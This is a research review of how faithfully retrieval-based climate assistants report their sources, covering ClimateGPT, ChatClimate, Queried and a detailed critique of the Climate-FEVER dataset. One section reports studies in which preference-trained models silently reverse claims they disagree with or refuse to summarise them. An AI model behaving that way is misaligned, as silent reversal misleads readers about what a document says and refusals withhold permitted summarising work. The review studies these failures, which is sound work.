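The models may not have known these local facts, in which case the input had nothing to conflict with. When asked to sort the inputs into true, counterfactual and fictional, the best model got 54% right and the smallest did little better than guessing. But the large models were almost equally faithful to inputs they had classed as true (4.94) and as counterfactual (4.92). The task may matter more, since restating a supplied fact leaves less room for memory than answering a question does. Some inputs did clearly conflict with what a model knew. When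 the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value.

### Training that overrides the text

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and to avoid harmful output. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, argue that this training also teaches models to alter claims they should only report. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models have learned and the other contradicts it. For example, one document reports that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other reports the reverse. The models summarised each document in one sentence.

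An LLM judge decided whether each summary reported the claim unchanged. It matched the majority verdict of five people on all 100 summaries they checked. The difference between the two faithfulness rates is the gap:

gap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The table shows some of them.

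| Model | Confirming | Opposing | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B, before preference training | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

Behind these numbers, Tulu-3 70B and Claude Sonnet failed in quite different ways. On documents with health misinformation, false science or social prejudice, Tulu-3 70B after preference training silently reversed the claim 47% of the time, so a reader would believe the opposite of what the document states. Claude Sonnet did this in about 1% of cases but refused to summarise in 47%, and refusals make up more than half of its failures in the table. A reader notices a refusal, and it would not count as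 unfaithful under Thulke and colleagues' definition. The gap therefore overstates how often Claude misreported a document.

There is good evidence that the data used in preference training affects faithfulness. In this further training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Tulu-3's gap grew sharply at this stage. Zahraei and colleagues suspected that the pairs penalised faithful summaries of objectionable claims, so they rebuilt the pairs to favour such summaries and repeated the stage on a smaller model. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

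There is weaker evidence that safety training in particular is the cause. Removing safety-related examples from the training data improved faithfulness on the sensitive documents by 7.5 points, but narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Models also had an average gap of 17 points on documents with false arithmetic and other harmless errors, where there is nothing unsafe to suppress. Conflict between the documents and what the models had memorized probably explains much of that gap. The training stages of Claude and GPT-4o are not public, so the cause in those models is inferred from the open models.

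The effect also appeared when the open models answered a question from the document in one sentence, with an average gap of 31 points on the sensitive documents. An explicit instruction to report only what the document states usually helped, but it made five of the fifteen models tested less faithful. Without the instruction, one of the five, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on documents about social groups fell by 26 points.

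### What carries over to climate answers

None of these experiments was designed around climate questions. The document pairs by Zahraei and colleagues include 52 on scientific misinformation, but the published examples concern a flat Earth and cold fusion. A climate assistant might well soften or reverse the claims of a document that denies global warming, and it might replace a figure in an old assessment report with a newer one from memory. Both inferences are reasonable, but these experiments provide no direct evidence for either.

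In its answer about the Global Stocktake, ClimateGPT gave 2023 as the start date, which its passages neither stated nor contradicted. The model seems to have recalled the date from training, but no one has tested this, and Thulke and colleagues point to another cause, unfaithful examples in its fine-tuning data.

Results from small open models may also not apply to the strongest models. The studies that edited passages or looked inside a model mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and they disagree about the effect of size. Abbas and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory, and Zahraei and colleagues found that they usually had larger gaps, but Kochelka and colleagues found that they were more faithful. Editing a passage and asking the question again requires no access to a model's internals, so researchers could run that test on a leading commercial model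 with figures from IPCC reports.

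## How faithful climate assistants are to the documents they retrieve

ChatClimate (Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early climate assistant that searches the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and answers with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It searches much as Thulke and colleagues' set-up does, picking the five chunks of the reports closest to the user's question. GPT-4 receives each chunk labelled with its report and page number, so the answer can include references.

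The standalone version could use only the chunks and had to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer. The hybrid version could also draw on what GPT-4 had learned in training, but had to mark each part of its answer as coming from the IPCC or from "in-house knowledge".

Vaghefi and colleagues put 13 questions to both versions and to GPT-4 without any documents. IPCC authors on the team scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and the hybrid version did best overall. They did not score faithfulness. The hybrid version scored 5 when asked whether the world can still limit warming to 1.5°C. Its answer said that carbon dioxide emissions from the energy system must fall by 35–51% by 2030, but the retrieved passage gives that range for "net CO2" emissions, without limiting it to energy. The passage comes from the IPCC's discussion of energy, so the answer may well be right,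 but a strict faithfulness checker would reject the claim.

All three systems answered that warming will reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, but their answers scored 5, 4 and 2. Both versions of ChatClimate cited a page of the IPCC's 2021 physical-science report. That page attributes the range to a 2018 IPCC report, which neither answer mentions.

### Support rates with and without the passages

Thulke and colleagues measured faithfulness using 334 open-ended prompts, including questions, writing tasks and brainstorming, that ClimateGPT's developers had held back from its training data. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with the retrieved snippets and once without them. GPT-4o then checked the claims in both sets of answers against the snippets. The Llama models in the table are open models from Meta, and the number after each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

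| Model | Support rate without snippets | Support rate with snippets | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 72% | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 70% | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 67% | 43 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 24% | 54% | 30 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 25% | 48% | 23 |
| ClimateGPT 70B | 27% | 30% | 3 |
| ClimateGPT 7B | 25% | 30% | 5 |

The answers written without snippets are a control. The snippets still supported about a quarter of the claims in them, because two texts on the same subject usually share some common knowledge. ClimateGPT 7B scored 25% in the control and only 30% with the snippets, so the snippets had very little influence on what it wrote. Llama 3.1 8B started from about the same level and reached 67%. Retrieval also raised the share of claims that the whole library supported from 59% to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 59% to 61% for ClimateGPT 7B.

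Using a newer model improved faithfulness much more than using a larger one. ClimateGPT 70B was no more faithful than the 7B version, and Llama 3.1 8B was more faithful than Llama 2 Chat 70B.

The comparison is not quite even. The general-purpose models were explicitly told to use only the snippets, while ClimateGPT received its default instructions, with the snippets in a special slot it was trained to use. GPT-4o also checked its own answers, which may have raised its score a little.

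### How the training data made ClimateGPT less faithful

ClimateGPT 7B and Llama 2 Chat 7B share a base model, so Thulke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in ClimateGPT's later training, focusing on instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from prompts paired with good answers. According to *ClimateGPT* (2024), which introduced the model, people wrote the climate examples in close cooperation with climate scientists. The developers also added irrelevant passages to some of these examples to teach the model to ignore poor search results.

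"Grounded" examples include added passages to imitate the input a model receives in a RAG system. In a closed-ended example, the prompt contains a text to summarise or extract information from. Thulke and colleagues checked how much of each human-written answer the accompanying text supported.

| Examples | Number | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, by senior experts | 74 | 93% |
| Grounded, by experts | 403 | 52% |
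| Grounded and open-ended, by non-experts | 2,368 | 43% |
| Grounded and closed-ended, by non-experts | 1,024 | 91% |
| Closed-ended only, by non-experts | 1,160 | 90% |

The answers in the largest group were the least supported by their passages. The writers listed the web pages they used, and software later attached the chunk that seemed most relevant, so an answer that drew on one or more whole pages came with only a small part of its evidence. The experts chose passages themselves, but only for the crucial claims. The answers in both groups may have been well researched, but a model trained on them learns to say much more than its passages support.

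Thulke and colleagues then retrained the 7B model without the roughly 3,300 grounded examples, which raised its support rate from 30% to 57%. They named this version ClimateGPT Faithful+. When they also dropped the closed-ended examples, the rate fell to 49%, so practice in summarising a supplied text seems to help a model use retrieved passages too. When they instead dropped the open-ended examples that had no passages, the rate barely changed, at 58%.

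This is strong evidence that the grounded examples caused the problem, because only the training data changed. The smaller differences are less certain, because the computing time that Thulke and colleagues report is just enough for one training run per version, and repeat runs might differ by a few points. The dropped examples also seem to have included about 1,000 that were 91% supported, so removing examples more selectively might have worked even better. For future work, Thulke and colleagues suggest keeping the examples and finding a supporting passage for each claim.

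### Does the improvement hold up?

The improvement also appeared with LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words. The share of answers in which it marked nothing rose from 6% for ClimateGPT 7B to 34% for Faithful+. The original model did about as well without seeing the snippets (the paper gives both 4% and 6%). GPT-4o reached 73% and both Llama 3.1 models 65%.

LettuceDetect and the Ragas method rank the models in much the same order but disagree about how faithful the best ones are. LettuceDetect detected nothing unsupported in 73% of GPT-4o's answers. The share of GPT-4o's claims that are supported should then be clearly above 73%, because its other answers must contain some supported claims too, but the Ragas method put that share at 72%. Unless the answers with no unsupported claims were unusually short, LettuceDetect must be the more lenient of the two.

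Faithful+ also did better on 1,013 questions about climate laws and policies, with a support rate of 58% against 44% for the original model. Both the questions and the passages came from the organisation Climate Policy Radar. The original model may have scored higher here than in the main test because software generated the questions from the documents, so the passages were more likely to contain an answer.

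The retrained model's answers were not always better to read. One prompt asked how ocean ecosystems support biodiversity and provide essential services. The original ClimateGPT described colourful reef fish, the darkness of the deep sea and species still awaiting discovery, and only 19% of its claims had support. Faithful+ had support for 92% of its claims, but it discussed forests and tree plantations because the snippets did. It also changed "provisioning services", a technical term for goods such as food that nature supplies, to "provisional services".

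### One source for every sentence

*Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (Schimanski, Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter format, in which every sentence must end with a reference to exactly one source. A checker can then compare each sentence with its source without splitting the answer into claims. A sentence passed if its reference had the right format and two versions of AttrScore both classified it as supported by the source.

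Their most realistic climate test used 261 questions and the passages that another assistant, ClimateQ&A, had retrieved for them from the reports of the IPCC and of IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity. On average, 28% of the sentences in GPT-4's answers passed, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5 and about 2% for two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 7B. GPT-4 scored 86% on questions and sources that language models had written.

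In these scores, a sentence also failed if its reference was missing or in the wrong format, so fewer than 72% of GPT-4's sentences about climate may have been unsupported. The IPCC passages contain many references to other works, which may have confused the models.

Schimanski and colleagues then trained the two small models to follow the format. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate 2,143 examples on more than 100 scientific topics. Each example had a question, a mix of relevant and irrelevant sources, and an answer. A first filter removed answers that cited an irrelevant source or left out the relevant ones, leaving 1,386 examples. A second filter kept only answers in which every sentence passed the check, leaving 669.

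Training on filtered examples gave significantly better results than training on the same number of unfiltered ones, while adding more examples of the same quality did not significantly improve them. This agrees with the ClimateGPT experiment, in which a smaller but better-supported training set produced a more faithful model. But on the climate test, the best small models only reached about the level of GPT-3.5, so most of their sentences still failed.

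### Expert verdicts on climate policy answers

The policy questions used to test Faithful+ came from *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, by Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024). They built Queried, Climate Policy Radar's prototype assistant, which answers questions about one law or policy document at a time.

The documents averaged 80 pages, and some had more than 1,000. The best search methods found only about 48% of the relevant passages in their top 20 results, with a language model judging relevance. Search worked worst for documents from South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. If the search misses a relevant passage, even a perfectly faithful model can give an incomplete answer.

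Sixteen experts from international organisations and national governments spent three weeks labelling 1,138 answers written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, two generations of Google's Gemini and the small open model Mistral 7B. At least two experts labelled each answer. Thulke and colleagues report that 58.9% of the labels were "faithful", 9.6% "not faithful", 28% "not applicable" and 3.5% "don't know". Excluding "not applicable" and "don't know", 86% of the labels were "faithful".

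That figure looks much better than ClimateGPT's support rates, but an expert who judges a whole answer at once can easily overlook an added detail. Juhasz and colleagues considered the faithfulness labels "too noisy" for testing automatic checkers, so they ran five checkers on 15,403 answers and compared the results with each other. The checkers often disagreed, and language models tended to rate their own answers as more faithful.

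In their main experiment, they generated about 192,000 answers from 550 documents. ClimateGPT 7B and the two Llama 3.1 models had almost identical faithfulness scores from every checker. A checker from the company Vectara gave all three 0.51 out of 1, and one that used Gemini gave them between 0.78 and 0.80. This conflicts with Thulke and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B was more than twice as faithful as ClimateGPT 7B. The two studies used different documents and prompts, but Thulke and colleagues' result seems more credible because they checked individual claims and included a control without passages.

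In the same experiment, asking the models to reason step by step made their answers less faithful than a basic prompt did. The Gemini checker's average score fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

No checker was reliable enough on its own, so Queried shows the user the results of three. One warning means the user should check the answer closely, and two or more mean it probably has serious problems. The cited passages appear beside the answer, with the most relevant words highlighted, because few users would open a separate document to compare. A simple text search can detect some problems. Answers with missing or made-up citations often had other unsupported content, as did answers that began with "I cannot respond" but still included a response.

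### Assistants on newer models

The newest model in these tests, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. No one seems to have published a support rate for a climate assistant running on a 2026 model. *CAIRNS* (2025) reports a faithfulness rate for a climate adaptation assistant, but that assistant uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model.

Some climate assistants now use agents or call external tools. *Developing trustworthy AI for climate services at scale* describes a chatbot for the UK's official climate projections that divides a task among several semi-autonomous agents. *GCA Framework* (Sheikh, Shehzad and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for the Gulf states that can call tools for flood forecasts, air quality and satellite images. In its test of tool use, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had format error rates of 19% to 21%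 and gave the tools wrong inputs in 12% to 17% of cases. An answer can be faithful to the data a tool returns and still be wrong, for example if the data are for the wrong city.

Tests from 2026 in other fields give a rough idea of how assistants perform today. In *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers rated 141 answers to ten questions about 31 documents from their own research. The assistant used a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, and could cite only chunks its search had returned. It was most reliable on questions about facts stated in the documents, and less faithful when it had to combine sources or resolve an ambiguity. Many climate questions are of this harder kind, such as how an estimate has changed from one IPCC report to the next.

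In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), people judged 78% of a RAG system's cited claims supported and 16% unsupported, using a small collection of research documents. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) covers an assistant for staff at a particle accelerator. About 73% of the assistant's citations were correct, and its citation recall, which usually means the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was between 57% and 66%. These figures are close to GPT-4o's 72%, but the documents and measures differ too much to show whether faithfulness has improved.

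A model can give better answers without being more faithful to the documents it retrieves. In a test on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that leading models' answers generally resembled the reference answers more closely, but that the models achieved this by drawing on memory rather than the retrieved passages.

### Additions that are true but unsupported

An addition from memory can be true and useful, as Thulke and colleagues point out about the year in ClimateGPT's answer. In their results, the snippets supported 30% of ClimateGPT 7B's claims and the whole library supported 61%. At least 44% of the claims without support in the snippets therefore had support elsewhere in the library, which suggests that they were true. This defence of additions is weaker for stronger models such as GPT-4o. The snippets supported 72% of its claims and the library 74%, which suggests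 that little of what it added had support elsewhere, although a strict checker may also have rejected reasonable inferences.

One objection to letting an assistant add to the passages it retrieves is that readers cannot tell from the passages which additions are true. One of the 13 questions for ChatClimate was whether glaciers in Scotland will melt, although Scotland's last glaciers disappeared about 14,000 years ago. The hybrid version replied that they were very likely to melt, citing IPCC findings on glaciers elsewhere and adding from "in-house knowledge" that the trend applied to Scotland. The standalone version replied that it did not have enough information, which was less informative but not misleading.

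The hybrid version at least labeled its addition, so readers can treat that part with more caution. But such labels help only if they correctly show where each claim came from. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages.

*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) argues that verifying a specialised answer requires a knowledgeable user and an answer grounded in sources. It also cites a small study in which people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT more and were willing to give up some accuracy for a more personal and fluent conversation. A glaciologist would notice the mistake about Scotland without needing the retrieved passages. But Vaghefi and colleagues warn that many other chatbot users may not know enough to check an answer or its references, and these users are the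 most vulnerable to additions that the passages do not support.

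## Climate-FEVER: how it was built and what it measures

Climate-FEVER (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used public collection of human labels for testing verifiers on climate claims. It pairs each of 1,535 climate claims from the internet with five Wikipedia sentences. People judged whether each sentence supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information.

Climate-FEVER is modeled on FEVER, a much larger collection of claims on general topics that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced in *FEVER* (2018). Annotators wrote FEVER's claims under strict rules, so the claims are short and simple, such as "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming." Climate-FEVER instead uses claims that people had made in public. One candidate claim combined, in a single sentence, an accusation that the IPCC had misled humanity about sea levels and a prediction of a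 cooling period driven by the sun.

### From the web to 7,675 pairs

Diggelmann and colleagues searched Google for climate keywords and collected more than 3,000 claims, half from scientifically informed sites and half from sites that doubt or deny climate change. Climate scientists then cast up to five votes per claim on whether it was verifiable. A verifiable claim had to be a single clear English sentence that needed little background, and a source such as Wikipedia had to be likely to contain evidence about it. About half the claims passed. One that failed was that "unprecedented climate change" had caused a sea-level rise of 0.0 cm at Sydney Harbour, which is inconsistent.

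For each of the 1,535 remaining claims, software chose five sentences from the English Wikipedia:

1. It picked out the names and topics in the claim and used keyword matching to find the ten most relevant articles.
2. It turned the claim and the sentences of those articles into lists of numbers and kept the 100 sentences closest to the claim.
3. A small language model scored each of the 100 sentences as evidence or not, and the five with the highest scores went to the annotators.

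Climate-FEVER's software searched whole Wikipedia articles, whereas FEVER uses only their introductions. The second and third steps were trained on FEVER's short claims, so the software may have been worse at finding evidence for long, complicated ones. If it missed a relevant sentence, the annotators never saw that sentence.

### From votes to a label

Annotators voted on each of the 7,675 pairs of a claim and a sentence. The label with the most votes became the verdict on the pair, and a tie counted as "not enough information". The five verdicts then determined the label of the claim:

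- supported, if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it
- refuted, if at least one sentence refutes it and none supports it
- disputed, if there are sentences of both kinds
- not enough information, if there are none of either kind.

One claim in the dataset is that, according to an article in *Science*, rises in carbon dioxide lagged behind rises in temperature by 200 to 1,000 years. The table gives the published verdicts, but the votes are invented to show how the rules work, including when there is a tie.

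| Retrieved sentence, shortened | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oceans are heating 40% faster than the IPCC predicted. | 0 | 0 | 4 | not enough information |
| In an Antarctic ice core, CO₂ rose with the temperature or up to 1,000 years later. | 3 | 0 | 1 | supports |
| In recent warming, CO₂ follows with a delay of only five months. | 0 | 3 | 1 | refutes |
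| Temperatures rose by 0.0 to 0.2°C between the 18th and 19th centuries. | 0 | 0 | 4 | not enough information |
| CO₂ was stable for 10,000 years and began to rise rapidly 150 years ago. | 0 | 2 | 2 | not enough information (tie) |

One sentence supports the claim and one refutes it, so Climate-FEVER labels the claim "disputed". If one of the three people who voted "refutes" on the third sentence had chosen "not enough information", that vote would have been a tie too, and the label would have been "supported". The "disputed" label also doesn't mean that scientists disagree. The ice-core sentence is about the ends and beginnings of ice ages and the other is about recent warming, so both can be true.

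A single retrieved sentence can decide a claim's label. Another claim is that a paper by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels attributes half the warming from 1980 to 2002 to urban heat islands, the extra warmth of cities. One of the five retrieved sentences confirms that they concluded this, and the other four are about their careers and earlier work. The claim is therefore labelled "supported", but the label shows only that the paper reached this conclusion, not that the conclusion is right.

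Two later papers incorrectly describe the claim label as a majority vote over the five sentences: *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) and *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024). Under that rule, the claim about urban heat islands would be labelled "not enough information".

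The final counts are 655 supported claims (43%), 253 refuted (16%), 153 disputed (10%) and 474 with not enough information (31%). Supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than two to one, which is odd because half the candidates came from sites that doubt or deny climate change. Annotators may have applied the "supports" label loosely, and the search may have found sentences that resemble a claim more easily than sentences that contradict it.

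### A baseline that lost to a constant answer

Diggelmann and colleagues trained a small language model on FEVER to label a claim given its five evidence sentences, then tested it on both FEVER and the climate claims. They left out the disputed climate claims because FEVER has none, which left 1,382. The model chose the right label for 77.69% of FEVER's test claims but only 38.78% of the climate claims.

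The Climate-FEVER paper describes an accuracy of 38.78% as slightly better than chance. It is better than picking one of the three labels at random, but a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 47%. The same program would have scored only 33% on FEVER's test claims, which are evenly divided among the three labels.

The model correctly labelled 10.5% of the supported claims and labelled 80% of them "not enough information". It correctly labelled 44% of the refuted claims and 75% of the claims whose correct label was "not enough information". One of the paper's two results tables swaps the rows for "supported" and "not enough information".

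Diggelmann and colleagues mainly blame the difference between real claims and FEVER's artificial ones, but the labels probably contributed too. A model that has learned from FEVER to expect a close match between claim and evidence will reject many of the looser matches that Climate-FEVER's annotators accepted.

### How far to trust the labels

The plan was to collect five votes on every pair, but the average was 2.4. The annotators worked in ten batches, and in six of these every pair had exactly two votes. With two voters, any disagreement is a tie, and ties are labelled "not enough information". According to the published agreement rates, the two voters disagreed on about 44% of the pairs in those six batches. Roughly 2,000 pairs, more than a quarter of the dataset, are therefore labelled "not enough information" because the two voters disagreed.

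Agreement among the voters was low. Diggelmann and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.334, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the ten values in their table, which range from 0.09 to 0.52, have a mean of about 0.28, or 0.29 if the batches are weighted by their number of voters. The reported figure may come from a calculation on all the votes together, but the paper doesn't explain it.

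Diggelmann and colleagues suggest that training and expertise improve agreement between annotators. A batch labelled by two people who had done the task before had an alpha of 0.43. The evidence on expertise is weaker, because the two batches they cite for it had alphas of only 0.28 and 0.11.

FEVER's annotators agreed with each other much more than Climate-FEVER's did. Thorne and colleagues had five people label the same 7,506 claims and measured a kappa of 0.68. They also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91% correct. FEVER's annotators had to find the evidence as well, which should have made their task harder, so the gap most likely comes from differences between the two datasets' claims.

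One Climate-FEVER claim is that human actions caused "more than 100 per cent" of the past century's warming. It is labelled "supported" because four of its five evidence sentences received that verdict. Those four attribute "most" of the warming to humans or call human activity its dominant or primary cause, and one includes the word "likely". The fifth also attributes most of the warming to humans, but its verdict was "not enough information". Four people voted on each sentence, and the paper's measure of their disagreement on this claim is the highest possible with four votes and three labels. They must therefore have split two to one to one on every sentence, so no verdict had more than half the votes.

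The claim about Greenland shows more clearly why annotators accept near matches. The claim is that the melting ice sheet is already a major contributor to rising seas, and that losing all of it would raise the oceans by six metres and flood many large cities. The five retrieved sentences put the rise at about 7 or 7.2 metres, and all five received the verdict "supports". This is a sensible way to read a public claim, because the main point is that the sea would rise by several metres, and a seven-metre rise supports that even more strongly than six.

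A strict verifier would reject the figure. In the test by Yue and colleagues, GPT-4 lost credit for accepting a salary that was off by less than 0.2%, but in Climate-FEVER a verifier would lose credit for rejecting a sea-level figure that is off by a sixth. None of the five sentences mentions that Greenland is already a major contributor, so a verifier that splits the claim into parts would find no support for that part. The example also rests on a single vote, although the paper states elsewhere that every sentence received at least two.

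Low agreement may also reflect unclear claims. Brandl and Eberle asked three people to read 520 of the dataset's retrieved sentences and mark the words that support or refute the corresponding claim. The 104 claims were chosen partly because they were easy to understand, but the average kappa between two people was only 0.36. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because agreeing on exact words is harder than agreeing on a verdict. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given. Some of the sentences retrieved for it were about specific periods, and one mentioned bears but not polar bears.

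The label "not enough information" depends heavily on what evidence the search finds. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that volunteers rechecked 618 FEVER claims using evidence that competing systems had found, and concluded that 87 claims labelled "not enough information" should have been labelled supported or refuted. The organisers had picked claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate of such errors is probably lower across FEVER as a whole. But a Climate-FEVER label rests on just five sentences, which leaves even more room for missed evidence.

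Diggelmann and colleagues call FEVER's method of combining verdicts into a claim label too naive, because the evidence often covers only part of a claim. They write that the labels exist only to measure a baseline, but many later users have treated them as the correct answers.

### What the dataset can test

Researchers can use Climate-FEVER's pairs of claims and evidence sentences to test the verifiers in faithfulness checks, including Ragas-type verifiers, because a system given a pair has to make the same decision as a verifier. If the system receives only the claim, it has to find evidence or rely on memory, which tests fact-checking.

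Neither test shows whether a model's own long answer is faithful to its sources. A model could judge every claim-evidence pair correctly and still add unsupported dates to its own answers. Each claim is a single sentence written by a person, so it doesn't have to be split or read in the context of an earlier sentence. The evidence is also easier to read than the chunks that a climate assistant retrieves from IPCC reports.

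The evidence is old as well. Some of the sentences mention events in 2019, and the paper is dated January 2021, so the copy of Wikipedia predates the IPCC's 2021 physical-science report. A system that answers correctly from newer research may therefore be marked wrong. Later datasets of climate claims use other sources of evidence.

### Scores with evidence supplied

Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Climate-Eval*, combined 13 climate datasets into 25 tasks and tested nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. From Climate-FEVER, they used the claim-sentence pairs rather than the labels for whole claims, so each model received one claim with one sentence and chose among three verdicts.

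Their measure is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines recall and precision using the same formula as in VeriScore. Precision here is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

The average macro-F1 was 0.43, or 0.46 when the prompt contained five solved examples. The best single result, 0.57, came from a model with no solved examples in its prompt. ClimateGPT 7B scored 0.15 lower than the Llama 2 model it is based on when the prompt had no examples and 0.11 higher when it did, so training on climate texts did not reliably make it better at judging evidence.

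Kurfalı and colleagues think the examples helped so little because the task requires outside knowledge. That seems doubtful when the evidence is in the prompt. Unclear labels may be a better explanation, since examples can't teach a model to predict which way two annotators will disagree. Kurfalı and colleagues left commercial models out of the tests because of their cost.

Brandl and Eberle tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best, Gemma 3 12B, had a macro-F1 of 0.54 on the sentences and 0.45 on the claims, where "disputed" is a fourth label.

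Bhatia and colleagues had earlier trained a small model on part of the dataset and let it retrieve its own passages from Wikipedia. It classified 59% of the remaining claims correctly with three labels and 80% with only "supported" and "refuted". A version without passages scored 49% and 75%, hardly better than always answering "supported".

They also trained the model to explain its verdicts, using either Climate-FEVER's sentences or 90 scientists' reviews from the website Climate Feedback. In a small comparison on 25 claims, three people tended to prefer the explanations from the model trained on the reviews. A Wikipedia sentence can be relevant to a claim without explaining well why the claim is right or wrong.

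### Scores when the model has to find the evidence

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *OpenFC*. They gave the models only the claim and asked for one of the four claim labels. GPT-5.4 was right 48.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 46.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.0%. Always answering "supported" would have scored 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored lower with web search than without it.

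| Claim label | Claims | GPT-5.4 correct without search | GPT-5.4 correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 655 | 78% | 74% |
| Refuted | 253 | 57% | 73% |
| Not enough information | 474 | 19% | 6% |
| Disputed | 153 | 1% | 1% |
| All | 1,535 | 48.6% | 45.6% |

These results are not good evidence that GPT-5.4 is bad at checking climate claims. The label "not enough information" means that five particular sentences did not settle the claim, and the model never saw those sentences. If it searches the web and finds good evidence, it will give a different answer and be marked wrong. The "disputed" label has the same problem, because it depends on which sentences the original software retrieved. On the supported and refuted claims alone, search raised the share of correct answers from about 72% to 74%.

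When Wang and colleagues tested on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, they left out the claims labelled as having no evidence. They did so because the label covers only SciFact's own collection of abstracts, and evidence may still exist on the web. The same reasoning applies to Climate-FEVER, but they kept its 474 claims labelled "not enough information".

Their own system, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to search and to decide when to stop, averaged 70% across six fact-checking datasets but scored only 47% on Climate-FEVER. There it recognised 83% of the refuted claims but only 6% of those labelled "not enough information".

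### As a test of search engines

*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search methods, turned Climate-FEVER into a search task. Each claim is a query, and the software has to find the Wikipedia articles that the dataset marks as relevant. MTEB, a larger benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, includes the same task. Developers of search software therefore often report Climate-FEVER scores that don't measure how well a system judges evidence.

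The search task doesn't fit the original labels very well. The benchmark reuses FEVER's collection of article introductions from June 2017, with 25 missing articles added by hand, but Climate-FEVER's sentences came from whole articles in a later copy of Wikipedia. The sentence an annotator judged may come from below the introduction, and a sentence about a 2019 opinion poll can't be in a 2017 copy. A search engine can therefore get credit for returning an article whose text in the collection doesn't contain the evidence.

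Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, found another shortcut. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a document is relevant to some query without seeing the query. It worked well on Climate-FEVER, probably because every claim is about climate, while most of Wikipedia is not. A search engine could rule out most of the collection by favouring climate articles. But the articles that the classifier rated highly were only slightly easier for search engines to find, so the shortcut may not distort the scores much.

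### Answering from the claim alone

Climate-FEVER has been public since 2020, with all its labels and no hidden test set, so recent language models may have been trained on the answers. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can judge claims without evidence. They gave five open models 907 supported and refuted claims, first alone and then with the retrieved sentences.

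| Model | Correct from the claim alone | Correct with the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 84% |

Always answering "supported" would score 72%, so scores just above that are not impressive. But the larger models clearly knew something about the claims, and the evidence improved their accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. On FEVEROUS, a general set of claims based on Wikipedia, evidence improved the same five models' accuracy by 14 to 20 points.

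Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the datasets in training and that this is hard to measure. The models may also know a lot about climate change, since many of the claims repeat arguments discussed online for decades. The scores can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model that ignores the sentences entirely can score almost as well as one that reads them, which is a problem for a test of faithfulness.

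In some conditions, a model did much better without the evidence sentences. Bernardelle and colleagues also placed these sentences inside a long passage from Wikipedia's article about llamas. When they appeared about four-fifths of the way through roughly 8,000 tokens of this text, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell to 44%, little more than half its accuracy when given the claim alone.

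## Other climate tests and what they check answers against

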